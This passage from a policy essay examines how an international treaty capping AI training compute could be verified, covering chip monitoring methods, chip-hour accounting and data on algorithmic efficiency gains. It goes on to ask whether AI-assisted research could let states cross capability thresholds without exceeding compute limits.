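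The re-run also has to take place somewhere that both sides trust. In Baker and colleagues' design, the inspecting side supplies and operates the computers, while the inspected side controls what leaves the building, so that little more than "match" or "no match" gets out. The difficulty is being sure that none of the many companies behind the equipment has built in a hidden weakness. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that re-running would need one to five years of development. By summer 2026 the hardware firm Amodo was building a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo also reports that a start-up, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100s where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its results.

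**Limiting the flow of data.** In a large training run, groups of chips work on different data and must keep combining their corrections to the model's weights. Answering questions in text requires much less communication between groups. Inspectors could therefore have the operator divide a data centre into "pods" of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between them.

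If a model has 100 billion weights and each correction takes two bytes, every exchange between pods involves about 200 gigabytes. Over a link that carries 10 megabytes a second, one exchange would take five and a half hours, while an ordinary training run needs one every few seconds or minutes. The same link could carry more than two million words of text a second.

Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods. It needs suitable network equipment, inspections and cameras, but no new chips or access to code, and they think states could introduce it within a year. It would hinder lawful work with images and video, which involves much more data. Training methods that need less communication would weaken it, so inspectors would have to keep revising the permitted speed. It also doesn't stop training inside a pod. At the rate worked out above, 128 H100s perform about 1.6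 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, so pods of that size could help enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP but not one of 10²⁴.

A more drastic version would use chips that can run models but not train them. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 update on Scher and Thiergart's report, notes a growing market for chips specialised for running models. A determined state might still be able to train models on these chips, because their makers have not designed them to prevent training.

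**Security devices in or beside the chips.** Some AI chips already have features that can produce a signed record of the software they ran. Such features could in principle give the clearest view of what a chip did, but they may not withstand an attack by the state that owns the chip. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in related Intel and AMD security technologies. Hardware flaws often cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

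It may be easier to put the monitoring in a separate, simpler device. One proposal is to enclose the chip and a small supervising computer in a sealed box that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that developing such boxes and fitting them to existing chips would take one to three years. Another proposal is to copy the traffic on the network cables and check it against the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for such a device but does not cover undeclared chips.

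**Measuring electricity.** Training usually keeps chips busier than answering questions does, and the difference shows in the power they draw. Researchers have used power readings to tell workloads apart when nobody was trying to fool them. A state could probably disguise the difference at some loss of efficiency. To make that harder, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors see the code once, record the electrical pattern of each approved job, and return only when later readings depart from that pattern. Experiments were still under way in November 2026. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used recordings from H200 chips that included training hidden among declared work for users.

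### Adding up the hours

Inspectors only need to explain enough of a data centre's computation that the unexplained remainder would be too small for a forbidden run.

A data centre with 20,000 H100s has about 175 million chip-hours available in a year. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, a training run that reaches it takes about 70 million chip-hours at 40% of the chips' rated speed. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for more than 105 million chip-hours, or 60% of the total, the remainder is too small for such a run. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a forbidden run takes only about 700,000 chip-hours, so inspectors would have to account for 99.6% of the total. Chips break down, wait for data and sit idle between jobs, so an honest operator could easily leave 0.4% unexplained, and inspectors would face constant false alarms.

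Even the looser limit is harder to check than this sum suggests, because the declared work may not account for everything the chips did. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again later. Scher and Thiergart describe an operator that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The extra operations are legitimate, but an inspector who doesn't know how efficiently the job ran cannot tell them from undeclared work. If the operator of the 20,000-chip site overstated the time its declared jobs needed by 10% of the site's capacity, 2,000 chips would be free all year. They could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the forbidden amount. Inspectors therefore need to add up these gaps across all of a state's data centres, and across years if a run can last that long.

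Restrictions on data flow largely avoid this problem. If a pod cannot take part in a large run, inspectors can disregard all its hours without knowing what it computed. A practical scheme might restrict most chips this way and use re-running only for those that need fast connections.

### Combining the methods

Baker and colleagues group the available verification methods into six layers, each of which could check compliance with an agreement on its own if fully developed.

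| Layer | What it would contribute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the work done | May not withstand attack by a state |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Both sides must trust the devices |
| Physical sensors | Power readings to compare with declared work, plus re-running | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depend on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
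| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without consent | Hard for others to check |

The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Their analysis also covers only the use of thousands of chips for months. Three thousand H100s perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, so a layer that worked as intended might still miss a much smaller run.

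Any verification scheme has to confirm that declared work took place as described, check that it was permitted, rule out undeclared work on known chips, and rule out hidden chips. A state that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors have a 30% chance of finding hidden chips and a 90% chance of catching each of the other violations, their chance of catching the state is about 30%. Raising the detection rate for false declarations from 90% to 99% by improving how declared work is re-run would not change that. Adding a second, independent method with a 50% chance of finding hidden chips would raise the chance of catching the state to 65%.

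Koopmanschap and Barten agree that hidden chips are the weak point, and that they become a bigger one as the limit on computation falls. They are more confident than the others about monitored chips, and expect that a combination of inspectors, cameras and devices could prevent violations there. Their confidence rests partly on the inspectors' ability to have the power cut off as a last resort. This would stop any training at the data centre, but a state that depends on AI for its economy or defence would be reluctant to agree to it. Scher and Thiergart, who want lawful work to continue, say that preventing violations on monitored chips is difficult.

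The most recent joint view comes from Shih and colleagues, the group of American, Chinese and other researchers whose paper the Safe AI Forum published in November 2026. They start by asking how to turn broad aims into concrete claims that someone can check. They then discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspectors' visits would presumably count as oversight, re-running a sample as proof, and network taps as infrastructure. The researchers say that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, involving public authorities and industry.

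Chinese participation matters because a state is unlikely to accept monitoring equipment that its rival designed alone. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an undated report on a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley, describes the community working on treaty verification in mainland China as "essentially nonexistent" and the field worldwide as tiny and short of money.

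### What a clean result would prove

If every step of the monitoring worked, the parties could be confident that no training run since the accounts began had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That would be enough to verify a compute threshold.

But the bound applies only to C in the formula E = A × C, so it would not establish what any model can do. It also does not cover models that a state trained before the agreement or copied from someone else. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a rule such as "trained with fewer than X FLOP" may not capture what governments want to prevent, and that someone still has to test the model itself.

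## How AI capability rises on hardware that already exists

If inspectors can cap the computation that goes into a model, a state that wants a better model has to get more capability from each operation. Developers already do this for commercial reasons. Some of their methods need a large training run, which a chip monitor could record. Others need only a few days on a single server, or no training at all.

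### Six routes to a more capable model

**More efficient pretraining.** The opening case is an example. Only the experiments use extra computation. The final training run is no larger than usual, so a monitor has nothing new to record. Re-running samples of the training wouldn't expose the new method either, because inspectors would learn only whether the results match.

**Better data.** In 2019 a typical public collection of training text contained about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 such collections drew on the whole internet, and their makers trained a separate program to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han (2026) describe this change and try to measure its effect in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. Filtering text takes some computation. Developers also have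 existing models write new training text, which takes more, but to a monitor this would look the same as a model producing text for users.

Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. The clearest evidence of what this adds comes from models with the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text at the end of pretraining. Anthropic's chief science officer published such figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The table gives some of them, as reported in a Chinese account of the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of ability into one scale.

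| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own text, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company. OpenAI gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. By comparison, the gap between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, two of its strongest models of 2026, is 9.5 points.

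Post-training once took far less computation than pretraining, but its share has grown. Much of it consists of generating trial answers, so a monitor could mistake it for serving users. Limits on the flow of data between groups of chips would probably hinder post-training less than pretraining. Some of the gain from post-training may happen only once. A forum discussion, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, includes the argument that developers were quickly raising the computation for reinforcement learning to the level of pretraining. Once they reached that level, further growth at the same speed would need more chips.

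A model's capability can rise when it uses more computation per answer. A model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion operations (FLOP) for each token it produces, so writing a million tokens of reasoning about one hard problem takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A user could make 500 million such attempts before using as much computation as a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A monitor could record that a data centre was busier, but not whether the chips were working on a thousand research problems or several million requests for recipes.

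In **distillation**, a developer trains one model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). Training a model of 10 billion weights on 10 billion tokens of those answers takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or a little over two days on eight H100s at 40% of their rated speed. A monitor looking for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would have no reason to notice. The student rarely outperforms its teacher overall, so distillation mostly spreads capabilities that some developer already has. But the teacher may belong to another country, and the student's developer may need only ordinary paid access to it.

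Programmers can make a model more capable by writing software that lets it run code, search files, check its own work or split a job among many copies of itself. Writing this software takes almost no computation and does not appear in training logs, although the model may then use much more computation on each task.

Developers adopted the last few routes together, so it is hard to say how much each has contributed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and computation per answer all increased within the same few months, around the time progress sped up. Epoch AI found no such acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of coding problems that allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. One explanation is that the newer models owe much of their advantage to extra attempts and tools. Epoch AI also notes that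 developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at tests of this sort.

### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much computation it took to reach the same score at different dates. If the best method of 2023 needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach that score and the best method of 2025 needed 10²⁴, efficiency rose ninefold in two years, or threefold each year.

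Threefold is also the most quoted figure, and it comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites that study for the claim that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about 3 a year. At that rate, the requirement halves every seven or eight months. In the opening case, where the treaty capped training runs at a tenth of the dangerous size, the margin would last about two years. The estimate now has mostly historical value because it predates the rise of reasoning models, which gained a lot from post-training.

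Patel and Han tested efficiency directly in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They then trained models on many combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. Because the training text varied, they compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy sets of questions rather than by loss. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had raised efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

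The 1.9 figure is well below threefold, but the two don't flatly contradict each other. Patel and Han used public recipes and data, left out post-training, and worked at a ten-millionth of the scale of a 10²⁶ run. They suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which can absorb poor-quality text. They also think that improvements to models kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit their test could not detect. The 1.9 is therefore not a reliable upper or lower bound for a frontier developer.

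Frontier developers have published less about their own efficiency, but Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. He adds, as 机器之心 reports, that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, even with no limit on the speed of its research. He still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it, but the size of a single training run has become a poor guide to the resulting model's capability.

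### The break in OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5 (2022). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, offered the figures as a step towards common limits. OpenAI measured every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

Scores are given in log-perplexity. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, its perplexity was e⁰·⁹⁹ ≈ 2.7, which means that its average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, equivalent to 2.5 tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, scored 0.761, and an unreleased model from the same month scored 0.732, both equivalent to close to two tokens.

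Most of the fall in loss is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the independent AI evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. METR puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). With unchanged methods, each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger multiple of computation than the one before, so a sudden acceleration needs explaining. People have proposed several explanations, which have quite different implications for chip monitoring.

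The least dramatic explanation is that OpenAI was making up for its own delayed progress. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, writing under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, it solved the problem around March 2026, applied two years' worth of ordinary human research at once, and used the computing power it had built up in the meantime for a series of larger runs. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that any other explanation has to be more convincing. Loss certainly did plateau. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss despite being almost three years apart, and that steady improvement began with GPT-5.3.

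Treaty inspectors who account for chip-hours could detect a larger run, which raises C even on chips the company bought long ago, but not the stored-up research, which raises A. A state could therefore cheat, without breaking any rule at first, by collecting better methods for two years, testing them only at small scale, and then using them all in a single run of permitted size.

Anthropic's figures give the catching-up account some support. Its models' loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. By November an unreleased model had reached 0.225, a decline of roughly 0.043 a year. The rate of decline therefore about doubled, while OpenAI's increased sevenfold, and even the doubling rests partly on comparing a released model with an unreleased one. METR has noted that part of the difference between the companies may come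 from OpenAI's flat period, which was less pronounced at Anthropic.

The break could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the shape of the curve. He also notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a tokenizer that produces them raises loss per token even if the model is just as good. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, the years before 2026 would look flatter than they were. But the change came in 2024, so it cannot have caused a drop in 2026 unless OpenAI switched tokenizers again. Neither hardware nor software caused whatever part of the break is an artefact.

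A more worrying possibility is that AI systems now do enough AI research to speed it up. This would be a software gain, but running those systems would take computing power, which a monitor would see as inference. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on one well-defined task, and making scripts faster is only a small part of AI research. But a faster script is itself a gain on existing hardware, because it lets the same chips finish more training in a day.

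If OpenAI's models improved so suddenly, general measures of capability should have turned upwards too. Neither ECI nor METR's own index shows a break in early 2026, and none of these accounts explains why. Three METR researchers suggested a possible explanation in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. The note had less review than METR's full reports. It says that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long series of tokens to work through a problem. OpenAI could have improved the second ability first, through post-training that barely moved loss, as it did with o1 and o3, and improved next-token prediction later. The capability tests let a model write at length, so they measure both abilities, and their trend can stay smooth while the source of progress changes. This would explain the mismatch between loss and the capability measures,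 but not why loss fell.

If this is right, inspectors could not use either loss or capability trends alone to measure how much software had improved. Loss does not reflect the gains from longer reasoning, and a capability trend can stay smooth even when progress switches from gains that need little new computation to gains that need a lot, or the reverse.

### Evidence from inside a developer

Loss figures plotted against dates mix A and C. Separating them requires data on how much computation the developer used. METR had access to such data at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks on the work between August and October 2026, equal to about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers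 and the use of AI.

METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but says other factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but researchers at Anthropic spoke of "signs of life".

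METR's finding about Anthropic is the best evidence so far that software alone can change the pace of AI progress, but it doesn't show what would happen if the stock of chips were frozen. Anthropic's training computation was already growing, and METR found only that it did not start growing faster. Under a freeze, that growth would no longer contribute to progress.

The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The scores cover well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are near the maximum score on a growing number of them. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a single jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

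The cause of Anthropic's speed-up is also disputed. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with later additions) that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited that doubling to AI assistants, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress did not accelerate at that time, so perhaps it made the same switch to large-scale reinforcement learning a year later and got the same doubling. On this view, Anthropic's speed-up still came mostly from software, but it would not lead to further speed-ups, as one from AI-assisted research might.

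Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, to avoid helping competitors. METR, an outside evaluator, had at least seen those estimates. Treaty inspectors would run into the same difficulty, and a government would have even stronger reasons to keep such figures from a rival state.

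### Can software progress feed on itself?

If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, progress could keep accelerating without any more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this possibility into a loop of three stages:

1. More capable AI supplies more research labour.
2. More research labour increases the total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments.
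3. More research effort produces more capable AI.

When computing power stays fixed, whether progress accelerates depends on the strength of the whole feedback loop between better AI and further AI research. Suppose that efficiency first doubles in 12 months, and that each doubling produces better AI, which doubles the total research effort. Each doubling is also harder than the last, because researchers have already used the easiest ideas. If each needs 1.5 times as much effort as the one before, the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months and the third takes less than seven. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27. AI does more and more of the research in both cases, but progress accelerates only in the first.

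Davidson thinks METR's findings strengthen the case for acceleration, but by different amounts at each stage. They bear most on the first stage, because a rise in capability worth about two years of earlier progress seems to have produced far more research labour than he expected. He has changed his mind only slightly on the second stage, since computing power could still hold the loop back. The findings would strengthen the case at the third stage even if progress doubled without much help from AI, as long as hiring and experiments did not speed up either, because each unit of research effort must then have yielded more than anyone thought. He concludes that the loop might or might not accelerate.

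### How much computation a new algorithm takes

The second stage depends on how much experimenting it takes to find and confirm a better method. To investigate this, Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier models they were based on. Where he could, he used the paper that introduced each innovation to estimate the total FLOP of all the paper's experiments, including comparisons run to see which parts of the method mattered, and the combined speed of the chips used.

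Many of the totals are very small. The experiments behind the transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 could repeat them in little more than a day. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers can confirm this without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. The tests of ZeRO, a method for spreading a large model's training over many chips, used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

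Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would still have been possible under a cap on computing power. About half would have been possible if no project could use more FLOP than went into training GPT-2, a 2019 model. The share is also about half if no project could use more than eight H100s. Eight chips are 0.04% of a data centre with 20,000, far less than the share an honest operator might leave unexplained. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and infers that American export controls on chips will do little to slow it in rival states.

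His method could underestimate or overestimate the computing power that innovation requires. Papers report experiments that worked, so the totals leave out failed attempts, and they often leave out the later, larger tests that convince a developer to trust a method. Both omissions make the estimate too low. But the researchers had plenty of computing power and little reason to save it. Under a cap, they would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner. The catalogue also excludes post-training and everything companies have kept secret, which now account for much of the progress at the frontier.

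The requirements are rising, too. Among innovations that took more than negligible computation, total FLOP grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), while the computing speed a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation would use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s and, excluding those that take negligible computation, about 10²⁴ FLOP. Caps at those levels might slow progress. But part of the growth may have occurred simply because researchers had more chips to use.

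### The case for a compute bottleneck

A simple formula shows how experiments could limit the speed of research even if AI did all the thinking:

S = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / L)

Here f is the share of research time spent waiting for experiments to run, L is how many times faster AI makes everything else, and S is the overall speed-up. Suppose f is a quarter. If AI makes the other work three times as fast, research as a whole goes twice as fast. If AI makes the other work ten times as fast, the overall speed-up is only 3.1, and it can't exceed 4 however fast the other work becomes.

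A doubling like the one METR estimated at Anthropic could therefore be close to the maximum speed-up. As Davidson says, METR's finding counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour hardly helps unless computing power also grows faster. It does not test the moderate view that experiments will limit progress to several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

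The share f may change, because better researchers choose better experiments and more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If together these halve the waiting time, the ceiling in the example roughly doubles. Even a ceiling of 4 would be high for a treaty, because if efficiency had been tripling every year and research then went four times as fast, efficiency would rise 81-fold in a year. A tenfold safety margin would then last about six months.

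The other reason for doubt is that some algorithms may help only in large training runs. Suppose a new method is no more efficient than the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in the size of the run. It is then 8 times as efficient as the old method at 10²³ FLOP and 64 times at 10²⁶. A researcher with a small budget would test it, find no benefit and drop it. A developer whose runs grow each year would find more and more methods of this kind worthwhile, and would record the benefit as algorithmic progress, although it came from having more computation. Davidson notes that if much of past progress depended on scale in this way, progress could slow considerably once training runs stopped growing.

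Patel and Han's results partly fit this possibility. They argue that much of the work on model design has made larger runs feasible by keeping calculations from becoming unstable or chips from running out of memory. Such innovations would lose most of their value under a cap. But in their experiments, better data made a larger difference than model design, and it did so in small runs. They also cite a remark by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that many past improvements in data look like something automated researchers could find by training small models on different selections of text and keeping whatever works.

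## Does a limit on computing power hold a capability threshold in place?

The opening case showed how a state could cross a capability threshold without using any more computation. The general argument behind it has five premises:

1. The states' commitment concerns what AI systems can do.
2. Outsiders can observe mainly hardware and how its owners use it.
3. The capability that a given amount of computation yields changes as algorithms improve.
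4. Outsiders cannot see how much it has changed.
5. It can change faster than the other parties can detect the change and respond.

If all five hold, verifying that a state has kept to the compute limit does not show that it has stayed below the capability threshold. The limit may still be useful, because a state that has to wait for better algorithms may reach the threshold years later than one that can run a larger training job.

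### How far the limit would have to fall

Imagine that the parties judge, on the day of signature, that no training run below 10²⁶ FLOP could produce a model over the threshold. In the formula E = A × C, algorithmic efficiency A is 1 on that day, so the most effective compute they are willing to allow is 10²⁶. To keep E at that level while A rises, they have to lower C:

limit after t years = 10²⁶ / gᵗ

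Here g is the factor by which efficiency grows each year. The table shows the results for three illustrative rates. The figures in brackets are the number of H100 chips that could reach each limit in a year, using the earlier figure of about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP per chip.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Limit after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10²⁵ (4,000) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ (2,000) | 1.3 × 10²⁵ (1,000) |
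| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ (2,600) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ (900) | 3.7 × 10²⁴ (300) |
| Tenfold | 10²⁵ (800) | 10²⁴ (80) | 10²³ (8) |

On the day of signature, a cheat needs about 8,000 chips. Three years later, it needs about 300 if efficiency triples every year, or a single eight-chip server if efficiency grows tenfold every year. These counts may be too high. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, assumes that chips use lower-precision arithmetic and spend more of their time computing. Each chip then performs about 2.5 times as many operations in a year, so about three chips would be enough instead of eight.

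If the parties know only that g is between 2 and 10, the right limit after two years could be anywhere from 10²⁴ to 2.5 × 10²⁵, a 25-fold range. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites published estimates that vary even more, from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At sixtyfold, the limit needed after three years would be so low that one H100 could reach it in about two weeks.

### Computation as a stand-in for capability

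States could avoid this problem by dropping the capability threshold and agreeing only to stay under 10²⁶ FLOP, much as the parties to New START agreed only to stay under a number of warheads. Inspectors could then verify exactly what the states had promised, but the agreement would no longer serve its purpose, since a state could automate AI research without violating it.

People who propose compute limits mostly see them as second best. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but say they would rather limit capabilities. They use FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. Scher and Thiergart also treat pretraining compute as a stand-in for capability, and warn that agreements may later have to cover post-training or inference.

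*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes a fuller case for the proxy. A regulator can calculate training compute easily, estimate it before training begins and check it without seeing the developer's methods. With the same algorithms, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model. But more compute only tends to lower a model's loss, models with lower loss only tend to be more capable, and more capable models only tend to pose more risk. Because each of these tendencies has exceptions, Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and would use it only as an initial filter. Regulators would then test the models above the threshold and decide on safeguards from the results.

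Filtering models by training compute is sensible for a domestic regulator, but it is a poor way to hold a capability threshold, because better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with too little compute to trigger testing. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission that Heim co-wrote, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability, which gets harder as efficiency improves.

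The two uses require opposite adjustments. A regulator who wants to catch only the leading models has to raise the compute threshold as developers train with more computation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Erben and colleagues favour raising the EU AI Act's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Treaty parties who want to hold capability constant have to lower their threshold.

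Training compute has also become harder to define. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised counting only pretraining, and they expected any change in the link between computation and risk to be gradual. Soon afterwards OpenAI released o1, which was far more capable than GPT-4o at the same pretraining loss. Counting only pretraining would have missed most of that gain. Erben and colleagues would by default count all computation that directly contributes to updating a model's weights. This includes reinforcement learning but not the extra computation a finished model uses to answer a hard question.

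### Inspectors in the laboratory

The second and fourth premises assume that inspectors stay in the data centre. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that they also work alongside laboratory staff, question them and have access to research projects, as inspectors do in other high-risk industries. It argues that an unapproved training run would then be extremely difficult to hide. That is plausible, but it concerns C. A state could still use an undeclared method in an approved run, and inspectors would have to recognise the method and work out how much it helped.

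In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes how a company might measure A. After training a new model, the company would need results from tests of last year's methods at several scales. It would use these to estimate how much computation those methods would have needed to match the new model's performance. In Davidson's invented example, the new model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the old methods would have needed 10²⁶, so efficiency rose about 3.3-fold.

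An inspector who saw those results could tell the parties how far to lower the limit. Laboratory access could therefore reveal the change that was assumed to be hidden, at least for developers the inspectors know about. This access has a serious drawback, because the same results show how far ahead a developer is, and Anthropic kept such figures out of METR's public report.

Testing declared models would reveal less. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and evaluate the resulting models, partly to keep up with algorithmic progress that happens despite the treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for a global "pause button", also recommends using capability tests to recalibrate the compute limit. If a declared model does much better than expected from its FLOP, the parties learn only a minimum value for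 A, because a state can keep its best methods out of any run that inspectors will see.

### Do the gains depend on large training runs?

Some algorithms help only in large runs, so a limit on the size of runs may also slow the growth of A. Davidson shows how to correct for this. In his example, he runs the new methods with the previous year's 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3 × 10²⁵. The old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, so efficiency at a constant scale has risen 2.5-fold, not 3.3-fold. Over three years, the lower rate would bring the treaty limit down to 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 2.7 × 10²⁴.

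Davidson's numbers are hypothetical, but he thinks the real correction is also small. He guesses that companies compare their methods every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time.

The correction might be larger under a treaty, because a falling limit makes training runs smaller instead of keeping them the same size. Each time the parties lowered the limit, they would undo part of the gain from methods that work best at large scale.

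Scale dependence therefore justifies lowering the limit more slowly than the headline rates suggest, but not leaving it unchanged. About half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier catalogue needed no more than eight H100s to develop, and Patel and Han found that better data helped even in very small runs.

### Margins, schedules and sudden jumps

The parties could start with a limit far below the level they fear. A safety margin of M lasts

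log M / log g years,

so a hundredfold margin lasts 6.6 years if efficiency doubles every year, 4.2 years if it triples and 2 years if it grows tenfold. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the computation behind leading open models of 2025, partly as a buffer against better algorithms. But nobody can say how large that buffer is, because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs. Barnett warns that governments may recognise the point of no return only after passing it.

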